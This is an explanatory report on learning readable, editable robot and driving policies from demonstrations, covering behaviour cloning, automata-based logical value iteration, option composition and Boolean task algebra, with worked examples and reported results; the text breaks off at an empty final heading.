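# Learning Readable and Editable Policies from Demonstrations

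## Imitation learning, planning and rules written as automata

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or the software that steers a car, on recordings of an expert doing the task. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the action the expert took in each. From these demonstrations, the agent learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the objective as approximating the expert's policy. The objective does not normally include finding a better one.

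Suppose an agent learns to drive from recordings of ordinary traffic, in which drivers run about one red light in ten. The agent learns to stop at most red lights and to run some of them. If its policy is a neural network, nobody can look up what it learned about red lights, because the same weights also hold everything else it learned about driving. Someone who sees the car run a light has no separate rule to correct. The usual fix is to gather better recordings and train again.

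Some cars on the road learned to drive roughly this way. At a live demonstration of version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, Elon Musk said that it has no line of code that makes the car stop at a stop sign, as InsideEVs reported; the system trains on video from Tesla cars and mimics human drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence for European regulators, lists the handling of traffic rules and signals among the "emergent properties" of a network that imitates good human driving. After allegations of traffic violations, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked how well the software detects and responds to traffic signals in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The allegations do not show that imitation is to blame, since a car can also run a red light because its cameras misread it.

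In *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the rules of the road as a small explicit table, separate from the details of movement. The agent plans with this table, so editing an entry changes how it drives. The method combines imitation learning with two older tools, planning in a Markov decision process and rules written as automata.

### Fitting the expert's actions

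The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as prediction: given the situation, predict what the expert did. For a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each action, training minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ a situation and $a$ the action the expert took in it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives essentially this loss as the standard one for probabilistic policies, with the recent history and the task added to what the policy can see.

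A small calculation shows what the loss does with bad driving. Take $n$ recorded approaches to a red light that all look alike to the agent, and suppose the driver ran the light in $k$ of them. If the policy runs the light with probability $p$, its loss on these recordings is

$$L(p) = -k\log p-(n-k)\log(1-p)$$

and the minimum lies at $p=k/n$. With 10 violations in 100 approaches, the best-fitting policy runs the light 10% of the time. Nothing in the loss marks those ten approaches as mistakes.

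The same thing holds for whole trajectories. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that minimising this loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's behaviour. They bound the distance between the distribution of trajectories that the learned policy produces and the distribution that the expert produces. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, zero when they coincide) is at most

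$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

for $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The bound covers experts who act partly at random, and nobody has to assume that the expert is any good. More data of the same kind therefore brings the agent closer to its demonstrators, violations included.

Having the agent always take its most probable action, instead of drawing one at random, prevents violations only when they are spread thinly over situations that look the same to the agent. In the example above, the agent would stop every time, since 0.9 is greater than 0.1. But if drivers run lights mostly at empty junctions late at night, and the agent can tell such junctions from others, running the light may be the most probable action there.

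Imitation can fail even when the demonstrations are faultless. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) call imitation the standard approach for driving systems that go directly from camera images to a path, but they note that most frames of a driving log show steady cruising. If hard braking fills 2% of the frames, it contributes a correspondingly small share of the training signal, and the recorded path never explicitly identifies the traffic light as the reason for the stop. Their baseline network predicted a path beyond the stop line in 7.3% of red-light cases. They then gave rare braking and launching more weight in training, and made the network predict the colour of the light and the position of the stop line as well. The retraining reduced overshoots only modestly, to 6.8%, and unintentionally raised false stops at green lights from 3.2% to 3.9%.

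### Planning in a Markov decision process

A cloned policy goes straight from situation to action. A planner works out where each action leads and how good that is, for which it needs a model of the world. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, for instance the cells of a grid;
- a set of actions $A$, for instance moves to a neighbouring cell;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
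- a reward $R(s,a)$, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the agent's next state depends only on its current state and action, not on how it got there. This assumption causes problems later.

The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect when it starts there. Value iteration computes the best achievable value of every state by starting from a guess $V_0$, usually zero everywhere, and repeating two steps:

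$$Q_{i+1}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

$$V_{i+1}(s)=\max_a Q_{i+1}(s,a)$$

The first step scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. The second keeps the highest score. As Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) recall in *Value Iteration Networks*, the values converge to the optimal ones as the sweeps continue, and the agent then acts optimally by taking the highest-scoring action in each state.

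A corridor of four cells illustrates the mechanism. Stepping into the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other move gives 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. After one sweep, the third cell has value 1 because the goal is one step away, and the first two cells still have value 0. The second sweep raises the second cell's value to 0.9, and the third sweep raises the first cell's value to 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the goal one cell per sweep, and an agent that always moves towards higher value reaches the goal.

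Planning this way requires knowing $P$ and $R$, which are not given in imitation learning. Tamar and colleagues avoided this requirement by building the two steps into the layers of a neural network, the value iteration network. Training on demonstrations then adjusts the network's internal rewards and transitions until the resulting plan agrees with the expert's actions. Araki and colleagues start from this network.

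### Propositions and automata

Rules such as "stop at red lights" concern events, and an event needs a name before a rule can refer to it. A proposition is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the car is at a red light" or "the robot has grasped the sandwich". In the grid worlds of Araki and colleagues, each proposition is tied to fixed locations, and the agent has a map from every cell to the proposition that holds there, which for most cells is "nothing".

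A finite state automaton is a set of states and rules for which propositions move the agent from one state to another. The states describe progress through a task, not locations in space. An automaton for packing a lunchbox might have one state for "nothing packed yet" and another for "holding the sandwich", and the proposition "the robot has grasped the sandwich" moves the agent from the first to the second. Every automaton in the 2019 work also has a goal state, where the agent should end up, and a trap state for forbidden events such as hitting an obstacle. The agent cannot leave the trap state, and ending there counts against it.

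Writing automata by hand is error-prone once a task has more than a few steps, so roboticists often write the rule in linear temporal logic and have software translate it into an automaton. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, which adds a few operators to the propositions.

| Symbol | Reading | True when |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg\varphi$ | not | $\varphi$ is false now |
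| $\varphi_1\lor\varphi_2$ | or | at least one of the two is true now |
| $\bigcirc\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ is true at the next step |
| $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ | until | $\varphi_1$ stays true until $\varphi_2$ becomes true |
| $\Diamond\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step |
| $\Box\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step |

"And" ($\land$) and "implies" ($\Rightarrow$) can be defined using "not" and "or". In the last two rows, $\Diamond\varphi$ abbreviates $\text{True}\;U\,\varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$, since $\varphi$ always holds exactly when it never fails. With $r$ for "the car is at a red light" and $e$ for "the light is green", Araki and colleagues write the red-light rule as $\Box(r\Rightarrow(r\,U\,e))$, which means that whenever the car is at a red light, it stays there until the light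 turns green.

### Go to a, then b, and always avoid o

The standard small example is a kitchen on a grid of 8 by 8 cells. The agent has to fetch milk ($a$) and then cereal ($b$) without bumping into furniture ($o$). The formula is

$$\Diamond(a\land\Diamond b)\;\land\;\Box\neg o$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $\Diamond b$ means that the agent eventually reaches the cereal. $a\land\Diamond b$ means that the agent is at the milk now and eventually reaches the cereal, and the outer $\Diamond$ means that this must be true at some point. The second half of the formula requires the agent to avoid obstacles throughout.

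The formula allows the agent to pass the cereal on the way to the milk, but an early visit to $b$ does not count. To forbid early visits, a designer would add $\neg b\,U\,a$, "no cereal until milk". Araki and colleagues use this pattern in another domain to keep the agent from going through a door before it has the key.

The corresponding automaton has four states: $S_0$ (milk still to come), $S_1$ (milk done, cereal still to come), Goal and Trap. The run ends when the agent reaches Goal or Trap, so only $S_0$ and $S_1$ need rows.

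| Current state | at $a$ | at $b$ | at $o$ | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | Trap | $S_0$ |
| $S_1$ | $S_1$ | Goal | Trap | $S_1$ |

Each cell of the table gives the next state. Araki and colleagues store the same information as probabilities in what they call the TM, which this report calls the transition table. For each current state and true proposition, it gives the probability of moving to each possible next state. In the kitchen example, every probability is 0 or 1. When the agent learns the transition table from data, the probabilities can be fractions, so a habit of running one red light in ten would appear as an entry of 0.1.

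### The automaton state as memory

An agent in the middle of a kitchen must fetch milk from the left edge and then cereal from the right edge. It should go left from the middle cell before it has the milk, and right from the same cell afterwards. A policy that sees only the agent's location cannot distinguish the two visits, so it has to treat them alike. The demonstrations contain both left and right moves from that cell, and cloning produces a mixture of the two. Ordinary value iteration over locations also fails, because the right action depends on where the agent has been, which violates the Markov assumption.

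To fix this, the planner works with pairs of a location and an automaton state. The kitchen has 64 × 4 = 256 such pairs, and the middle cell paired with $S_0$ is a different situation from the middle cell paired with $S_1$. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the assumption holds again, and logical value iteration can compute a value for every pair.

Araki and colleagues measured the difference over 5,000 runs in the kitchen. Their planner, which tracks the automaton state, visited both goals in the right order in 99.84% of runs. The value iteration network, which uses only location, did so in 38.92%. It went only to the cereal in 34.10% of runs, only to the milk in 19.88%, to both in the wrong order in 5.28%, and to neither in 1.82%. The comparison is unequal by design, since only the planner had the automaton state. A third network, which kept the automaton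 state but did not plan with the transition table, got the order right in 99.20% of runs. The correct order therefore comes from tracking the state, whether or not the planner uses a readable table.

A policy could also get its memory from the full history of observations, and many cloned policies take some history as input. In principle, such a policy can infer whether the agent has already visited the milk. The automaton state represents the part of the history that the rule depends on as one of four values, each with a plain meaning to a person.

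How much this memory helps depends on the task. In a domain with four keys and four doors to take in a fixed order, the location-only network failed in all 1,000 runs, while the planner with the automaton succeeded in all of them. In a simplified driving domain with one destination, obstacles, red lights and a preference for the right lane, the location-only network did slightly better, at 99.90% against 99.60%. Araki and colleagues explain that reaching the destination is the only sequential goal there, and that a network can express the other rules as rewards attached to places. The network then obeys the red-light rule without storing it as a rule, so an operator can check what it learned about red lights only by examining a map of rewards.

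## What it means to read, edit and combine policies

To correct a policy, an operator has to find the rule behind the behaviour and change it. Since 2018, Araki and colleagues have called policies that allow this "interpretable" and "manipulable". In 2021 they added "composable", for policies whose parts can be reused in other policies. The meanings of these terms overlap, and their definitions changed from one publication to the next.

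### How the definitions tightened

On a 2018 poster, Araki and colleagues called a policy interpretable if its structure and weights are "grounded directly in a formal language". They called it manipulable if a human operator "can easily modify the learned policy" to produce similar but different policies. The second definition doesn't specify what the operator changes or how much work follows, so a neural network that an engineer can fine-tune in an afternoon might qualify.

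Araki and colleagues closed that gap in their 2019 paper. They call a method "interpretable" if it learns an automaton together with the policy. They call it "manipulable" if an operator can get new policies by modifying the learned automaton, without relearning, so fine-tuning no longer counts. The definition of "interpretable" is still too loose, since a method could learn an automaton alongside a policy that doesn't use it. The same paper includes such a case, a comparison network that has a readable table but doesn't use it in planning.

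*Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations with a Learned Automaton Prior* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) gives the next version of the definitions. A policy is interpretable if an automaton defines the relations between its high-level actions. The comparison network does not meet this definition because its table defines nothing about what it does. A policy is manipulable if a user who changes the automaton's transitions can "produce predictable changes in the learned behavior". The 2019 paper mentioned predictability in its introduction but did not make it part of the definition. The 2020 paper gives no measure of predictability. In practice, the test in both papers is to choose the new task in advance, edit the table to match, and count how often the agent carries out that task.

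### Finding a rule, using it and foreseeing a change

The definitions bundle together three requirements, and a policy can meet some of them without the others.

The operator must be able to find the rule. The location-only network in the driving domain does not allow this, because its map of rewards has no entry for red lights that the operator could change.

The policy must also use the rule that the operator finds. When Araki and colleagues edited the table of their comparison network, the network kept attempting the old task.

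Finally, the operator must be able to foresee what a change will do. The operator may be unable to do so even when the rule is explicit and in use, as with Reward Machines (Toro Icarte et al., 2018). In this method, the designer supplies an automaton, and the agent learns a separate sub-policy for each of its states. In the kitchen task, where the agent must fetch milk and then cereal, the sub-policy for the first state learns to fetch milk. If someone swaps milk and cereal in the automaton, that sub-policy still heads for the milk, because it was trained under the old automaton. More generally, Araki, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Logical Options Framework* that after a change to the automaton's structure, the old sub-policies are not guaranteed to satisfy the new automaton without retraining.

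The ability to predict an edit's effects also depends on the reader. In the 2020 driving experiment, the agent learned an odd table in which it cannot reach its destination until it has met a green light. If an operator thought the green-light transition was unnecessary and removed it, the agent could never reach its destination. The operator could have predicted this by reading the whole table, but not by assuming the usual rules of the road.

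### Skills for subgoals

Editing changes a learned policy directly, whereas composing combines policies into a new one. Composing does not require anyone to read the policies being combined.

A common kind of part is the option, a reusable skill that runs for several steps before it hands back control. The idea goes back to work by Sutton, Precup and Singh in 1999. An option $o$ has five components:

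- an initiation set, the states in which it can start;
- a policy $\pi$, which chooses the movements while it runs;
- a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that it stops in state $s$;
- a reward model $R_o(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}r_i\right]$, the discounted reward that the agent can expect if the option starts in $s$ and runs for $k$ steps, with $r_i$ the reward at step $i$;
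- a transition model $T_o(s'\mid s)=\sum_{k}p_o(s',k)\,\gamma^k$, where $p_o(s',k)$ is the probability that it stops in $s'$ after $k$ steps.

The last two components let a planner treat a whole trip as one action. It needs the trip's cost and endpoint, but not the individual movements.

The Logical Options Framework builds on this. The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic and splits the formula into a liveness part (what must happen) and a safety part (what must never happen). The liveness part names the subgoals, such as "at the grocery store". For each subgoal, the agent learns one option that reaches it from anywhere. It learns these options by trial and error, without demonstrations, from rewards that include penalties for breaking safety rules. Software translates the liveness part into an automaton, so the agent does not learn it.

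The planner then chooses which skill to run for every pair of automaton state $f$ and location $s$. In the experiments $\gamma=1$. If every option reaches its subgoal, and if events outside the agent's control (such as a phone call) are left aside, the planning equations reduce to

$$Q(f,s,o_p)=R_F(f)\,R_{o_p}(s)+V(f',s_p),\qquad V(f,s)=\max_{o}Q(f,s,o)$$

Here $o_p$ is the option for subgoal $p$, $s_p$ is the place where $p$ is true, and $f'$ is the automaton state that follows $f$ once the agent reaches $s_p$. The weight $R_F(f)$ is 1 in all the experiments.

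Suppose a robot has to put either a sandwich or a burger into a lunchbox, and each step has a reward of −1. The sandwich is 2 steps away and 9 steps from the lunchbox. The burger is 4 steps away and 3 steps from the lunchbox. A greedy planner picks the nearer food and takes 2 + 9 = 11 steps. The equations give the sandwich route a value of −11 and the burger route a value of −7, so the robot fetches the burger.

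Araki and colleagues define composability as the ability to rearrange learned low-level components to satisfy arbitrary tasks. They tested it on four tasks in three simulated settings: a delivery grid, a two-link arm and a robot arm that packs items into a box. With the skills fixed, the planner found a policy for a new task in 10 to 50 retraining steps, without new experience. A variant that was not given the automaton's transitions, and learned which skills to choose by trial and error, took about 50 to 250 steps. The greedy planner needed no retraining, but its routes can be arbitrarily bad.

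In the two settings with continuous movement, reusable skills earned lower final returns than Reward Machines, which took about ten times as long to train. Araki and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy trained for one whole task can swing the arm through one subgoal on its way to the next, while separate skills cannot coordinate like this.

The framework has a proof that the composed policy completes the task and performs as well as a planner that works with single movements. The proof requires, among other things, that each subgoal is a single location and that the automaton's goal is always reachable through subgoals alone. It does not guarantee that the agent obeys the safety rules. Breaking a safety rule carries a finite penalty and never finishing carries an infinite one, so if the only road home runs through a lake, the agent drives into it. A designer can reverse this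 priority by ending the run at the first violation, but then the agent is no longer guaranteed to finish.

### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

Options run one after another, but tasks can also combine within a single step, as in "fetch something blue and square". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) showed how an agent that has learned a few base tasks can solve any "and", "or" and "not" combination of them without further learning. The tasks share one world and differ only in which goals give a high final reward.

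Ordinary value functions do not combine this way, because they record only the return from the best goal. The method therefore learns an extended value function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent is pursuing goal $g$, with a large penalty for ending at any other goal. The operations are then

$$\bar Q_{1\lor 2}=\max(\bar Q_1,\bar Q_2),\qquad \bar Q_{1\land 2}=\min(\bar Q_1,\bar Q_2),\qquad \bar Q_{\neg 1}=\bar Q_{\mathcal U}+\bar Q_{\varnothing}-\bar Q_1$$

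where $\mathcal U$ is the task in which every goal pays and $\varnothing$ the task in which none does.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for a wanted object and −0.1 for an unwanted one. It has learned "blue" and "square" separately.

| Object pursued | "blue" | "square" | "blue and square" | "blue or square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue square, 5 steps away | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
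| blue circle, 2 steps away | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| purple square, 3 steps away | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |

The agent fetches the object with the highest number in a column. It fetches the circle when using "blue" alone and the purple square when using "square" alone. When it uses the minimum of the two numbers for each object, it fetches the blue square, which it would not have fetched under either policy alone.

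No row contains more than two different numbers, because an object has one value when it is wanted and one when it is not. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this holds for every task of this kind in a deterministic world. The agent therefore has to learn only $\bar Q_{\mathcal U}$ and $\bar Q_{\varnothing}$. To combine tasks, it works out the set of wanted goals, using intersection for "and", union for "or" and complement for "not", and looks up the matching values. The original design also required roughly $\log_2 n$ base tasks for $n$ goals, but training on them did not improve the final policies in the experiments.

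The result no longer holds when actions have random outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct worlds in which each of the $2^n-1$ non-empty sets of wanted goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 sets, too many to build from a small library of learned values. In their 16-goal grid world, composed policies stayed close to the optimum when the agent rarely slipped and fell further below it as slips became more frequent.

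This algebra cannot express an order of goals, because a run ends at one goal. Skill Machines add a finite state machine in which each state runs a Boolean combination of skills. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe them as an extension of the algebra to temporal logic.

### Two meanings of "avoid"

In the original algebra, "not" stops the agent from finishing in a place but not from passing through it. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) illustrates the problem with a waste truck that must keep out of residential zones while it carries hazardous waste. A policy composed for "hazardous-waste plant and not residential" ends at the right plant but may take the truck through residential zones on the way.

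They define two stricter kinds of path. A minimum-violation path reaches the goal through as few unwanted regions as possible, with all unwanted regions counted equally. A prioritized-safety path never enters certain forbidden regions and passes through as few of the other unwanted regions as possible.

Penalties in training produce both kinds of path. An ordinary step has a penalty of $c$, a step through an unwanted region $\eta c$, and a step through a forbidden region $\eta^2 c$, where $\eta$ is at least the length of the longest detour the agent might need. With $c=0.1$ and $\eta=50$, the penalties are 0.1, 5 and 250. A detour of 40 ordinary steps then has a total penalty of 4, less than that of a single step through an unwanted region.

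Minimum violation is weaker than prioritized safety, but it composes more easily because the formula for "not" still works. For prioritized safety, the designer has to train a separate policy for each "not", and two such policies may prefer different routes around their forbidden regions. The agent can then go back and forth forever, which Leahy and colleagues call chattering. They built a small grid to provoke it. The agent had to reach a region labelled both A and B while avoiding C and D, but from some starting points every route crossed a forbidden or unwanted region. The minimum-violation policy went through D. With two separately trained avoidance policies, the agent chattered. A single policy trained in advance to avoid both C and D went through E, which was unwanted but not forbidden.

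Separately trained avoidance policies often worked in the other experiments, but the proof does not cover using several of them at once unless the agent also learns extra routes. Without those routes, the guarantee holds only if the designer knows beforehand which prohibitions will apply together.

### Banana first, by editing and by recombining

The lunchbox task from the 2019 paper shows how the two approaches differ. The robot packs a sandwich or a burger, and then a banana. The new task is to pack the banana first. The learned automaton has four states before the goal.

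| Automaton state | What moves the task on, as learned | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | sandwich or burger | banana |
| $S_1$ | lunchbox | lunchbox |
| $S_2$ | banana | sandwich or burger |
| $S_3$ | lunchbox | lunchbox |

To edit the policy, the operator redirects the entries for sandwich, burger and banana in $S_0$ and $S_2$. The planner then recomputes its values with the new table. Both states have to change. If the operator changed only $S_0$, the robot would pack the banana and then go back to fetch it again, because $S_2$ would still require it.

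To recombine skills instead, a designer needs one skill each for the sandwich ($a$), the burger ($b$), the banana ($c$) and the lunchbox ($d$). The designer writes the new task as

$$\Diamond(c\land\Diamond(d\land\Diamond((a\lor b)\land\Diamond d)))$$

and the software builds a new automaton from it. The planner runs the banana skill, the lunchbox skill, whichever food skill is cheaper, and the lunchbox skill again. Nobody has to understand the old automaton.

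Editing a policy requires demonstrations of the original task and a method that recovers the automaton from them. The 2019 method also required telling the agent the current automaton state at each step of training, but the 2020 method did not. Recombining skills requires no demonstrations, but the agent must practise every skill beforehand, and someone must be able to write down the whole task.

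Recombining skills can produce longer tasks. Packing a sandwich, then a burger, then a banana takes six states before the goal, but the learned table has only four, so redirecting its entries is not enough. The four skills can be combined to do this task, and they would also work for longer ones that involve no new item. Skills can also work in continuous space, while the 2019 planner computes values for every cell of a grid.

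Editing a policy keeps the rest of what the agent learned from the demonstrations, including habits nobody wrote down. An operator who finds that the agent runs red lights 10% of the time can change that rule and leave the other learned rules alone. A designer who starts from a formula has to state those other rules too, and will leave out any they don't know about.

An edit can also forbid an action at one stage of a task and allow it at another. In a 2020 experiment with a robot opening a locked cabinet, Araki and colleagues edited the policy so that checking the cabinet at the start led to the trap state, which made the robot fetch the key first. After that, the robot was allowed to check the cabinet. In the Logical Options Framework, safety rules cannot depend on progress through the task, because the agent trains each skill without reference to the task. The planner can delay the cabinet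 skill, but it cannot stop the key skill from taking the robot past the cabinet. As a workaround, Araki and colleagues describe training every skill for every state of the safety rules.

### Where editing and composing meet

If the designer keeps the lunchbox skills and replaces only the automaton above them, this is composition by the 2021 definition, since it rearranges learned parts to satisfy a new task. It also fits the 2020 idea of manipulation, since changing the automaton's transitions changes behaviour predictably. The designer could skip the formula and redirect the table entries by hand, as the operator did. The "retraining steps" do not really distinguish the two cases, because they are steps of value iteration that use no new experience, and the 2019 planner also runs value iteration after an edit. The remaining difference is that one agent learned its automaton from demonstrations,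 while the other received it from a designer.

The meanings of these terms shifted. In the conference slides for *The Logical Options Framework*, Araki, Li and colleagues illustrate "interpretable" by asking a cook "What are you doing?" and "composable" by asking "Can you modify it?" The requested change is to cook the meat for two more minutes and use a different oil, which in 2018 would have counted as manipulation.

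Boolean composition also overlaps with editing. In a deterministic world, a list of wanted goals determines the composed policy. Removing "burger" from that list both combines two tasks with "and not" and edits a readable rule.

Still, neither property implies the other. In one experiment by Leahy and colleagues, the policies are composable but not manipulable. They are neural networks that take images as input, such as one for reaching squares and one for staying away from purple. An operator can combine them at will, but if the network for squares has learned a wrong behavior, it has no entry to correct, and someone has to retrain it.

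The 2019 planner is nearly the reverse case. An operator can edit its table, but the agent learned its movements, rewards and rules together for one task, so the operator can't take out a self-contained skill, such as fetching a banana, and reuse it in another policy. In 2021, Araki and colleagues described their earlier method as having "limited composability". They had suggested a partial remedy in 2019: learning the movements separately from the automaton so that several tasks could share them.

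## Planning that uses the learned rules

Editing a transition table changes behaviour only if the agent uses the table to choose its actions. Araki and colleagues build the table into the planning. After an edit, the agent recomputes the value of every pair of location and automaton state and acts on the new values.

### One copy of the map per automaton state

The planning problem can be pictured as four copies of the kitchen grid, one for each automaton state. The agent starts in the $S_0$ copy and moves around it as on an ordinary map. When it steps onto the milk, it continues from the same cell in the $S_1$ copy, where the cereal cell leads to the Goal copy. Furniture leads to the Trap copy from both $S_0$ and $S_1$. The cereal cell in the $S_0$ copy has no link to another copy, so reaching the cereal before the milk leaves the automaton state unchanged.

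Roboticists call this structure the product of the map and the automaton. The map determines which cells are neighbours and where the milk is, while the automaton determines only the links between copies of the map. Editing the transition table therefore changes those links but not the map, and the same table still works after someone moves the milk.

### Moving value between copies

Logical value iteration adds a third step to ordinary value iteration, and this step uses the table. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations*, give the equations in essentially this form (with $u$ for an action here, because $a$ will stand for a proposition):

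$$Q(s,f,u)\leftarrow R(s,f,u)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,u)\,V(s',f)$$

$$\hat V(s,f)\leftarrow\max_u Q(s,f,u)$$

$$V(s,f)\leftarrow\sum_{f'}TM(f'\mid f,M(s))\,\hat V(s,f')$$

Here $f$ is the automaton state, $M(s)$ is the proposition that is true at location $s$, and $TM$ is the transition table.

The first two lines are ordinary value iteration inside each copy. On their own, they cannot pass value from one copy to another, because every move ends in a cell of the same copy. If only the Goal copy gave a reward, every cell in $S_0$ and $S_1$ would stay at zero, and the agent would have no reason to fetch anything.

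The third line supplies the links by relating two values. $\hat V(s,f)$ is the value of leaving cell $s$ with the automaton in state $f$, and $V(s,f)$ is the value of arriving there in state $f$, when the proposition at $s$ may still change the state. The two are equal at an empty cell. Arriving at the milk in $S_0$ has the same value as leaving that cell in $S_1$.

The sum in the third line matters when a learned table contains fractions. If the agent enters the "red light" state with probability 0.9 and stays in the ordinary driving state with probability 0.1, the value of arriving at the light is 0.9 times the value of the "red light" state plus 0.1 times the value of the driving state.

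### Three cells and two tables

A row of three cells illustrates the calculation. Proposition $a$ is true in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 2, and $b$ is true in cell 3. The rule is "$a$, then $b$", so visiting $b$ before $a$ does not count. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in the goal state and 0 otherwise, and it never leaves the goal state after reaching it. The discount factor is 0.9.

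In the goal state the agent collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. The other values of arriving follow from that.

| Automaton state | Cell 1 ($a$) | Cell 2 (start) | Cell 3 ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ ($a$ still to come) | 8.10 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| $S_1$ ($b$ still to come) | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Goal | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In $S_1$, arriving at cell 3 completes the task, so cell 3 has the goal's value of 10. Cell 2 is one move away and has a value of 9, and cell 1 has a value of 8.1. In $S_0$, arriving at cell 1 switches the automaton to $S_1$, so the two entries for cell 1 are equal.

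From the start, moving left is worth $0.9\times 8.1=7.29$. Moving right takes the agent to $b$ too early, and it has to come back through cell 2. Reaching $b$ at this point is worth $0.9\times 7.29=6.56$ and moving right is worth $0.9\times 6.56=5.90$, so the agent goes left.

If we swap $a$ and $b$ in the table, $b$ leads from $S_0$ to $S_1$ and $a$ leads from $S_1$ to Goal, while $a$ does nothing in $S_0$ and $b$ does nothing in $S_1$. The cells, moves and rewards stay the same. The recomputed values are a mirror image of the old ones, so left is worth 5.90 and right is worth 7.29. The agent now goes right, without any new demonstrations.

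### A value iteration network for each automaton state

The 2018 and 2019 versions carry out these steps inside a neural network that extends the value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues. That network uses a convolution, which replaces the number in each cell with a weighted sum of the numbers in and around it, with the same weights across the grid. Each action has its own set of weights, which represent the discounted chances of landing in each neighbouring cell. The network then keeps the largest result for each cell, which completes one sweep of value iteration. Tamar and colleagues repeat the sweep a number of times proportional to the size of the grid, so that value can spread from the goal to every cell.

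Araki and colleagues run one such network for each automaton state. The networks share the movement weights, since walking works the same way before and after the agent has the milk, but each has its own reward map and value map. After every sweep, the transition table mixes the value maps, as in the third equation. Training adjusts the rewards and movement weights until the plan reproduces the expert's actions. It also fits the transition table, using prediction of the next automaton state as a second training signal.

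The agent also uses the table after training. Araki and colleagues give it only its initial automaton state. At each step, it takes the best action for its current state and uses the table to work out the next state.

The learned rewards and movements may differ from the true ones. Araki and colleagues expect some errors in them that barely affect the plan. More seriously, the 2019 network could store part of a rule in its rewards instead of the table. It learns a separate reward map for $S_0$, so it could learn a bonus for reaching the milk in that state. The bonus would remain after an edit to the table and keep drawing the agent to the milk. The 2020 version prevents this by making the reward depend only on the automaton state.

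### A readable table that the agent does not use

The comparison network of Araki and colleagues shows what planning with the table contributes. Like the planner, it keeps a value map for each automaton state, but between sweeps it passes values between the maps through a convolution, whereas the planner uses its learned table. For each cell, the convolution computes a weighted sum of the cell's values in all the automaton states and of markers for the proposition that is true there.

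In the kitchen, an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. The comparison network predicted the next automaton state correctly 99.73% of the time, against 99.71% for the planner. It also completed the task almost as often. (The 2018 paper prints a success rate of 99.76% for the network in one place and 99.20% in another; the 2019 paper has 99.20%.)

Araki and colleagues then edited both tables. For the kitchen, they reversed the order of milk and cereal, the same swap as in the three-cell example. For the lunchbox, they made the robot pack the banana first.

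| Success rate | Planner | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, milk first, as demonstrated | 99.84% | 99.20% |
| Kitchen, cereal first, trained on new demonstrations | 99.70% | 99.30% |
| Kitchen, cereal first, by editing the table | 99.80% | 6.30% |
| Lunchbox, banana last, as demonstrated | 83.20% | 71.90% |
| Lunchbox, banana first, trained on new demonstrations | 89.80% | 90.60% |
| Lunchbox, banana first, by editing the table | 95.00% | 1.10% |

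The new tasks were not too hard for the comparison network, which learned both of them from new demonstrations.

Another pair of edits shows even more clearly that the comparison network does not use its table. Araki and colleagues edited the lunchbox table once to require the sandwich and once to require the burger. The planner chose the right item every time. The network chose the sandwich about 58% of the time when the sandwich was required and the burger about 43% of the time when the burger was required, so it picked slightly more sandwiches than burgers in both cases.

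On longer tasks, the comparison network succeeded less often than the planner even before any edit. With four keys and four doors, the network succeeded in 82.80% of runs and the planner in all of them. In the lunchbox task, the planner succeeded in 83.20% of runs, 11 percentage points more than the network. A planner with a hand-written lunchbox table had the same success rate, so the learned table is unlikely to have caused the planner's failures.

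Neither a high success rate nor an accurate, readable table is therefore evidence that an operator can edit a policy. The comparison network had both in the kitchen. To test whether edits work, someone has to change the table, run the agent and count how often it succeeds. The same is true of an automaton that an engineer extracts from a finished network to explain it, because changing the automaton does not change the network.

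### The cost of planning

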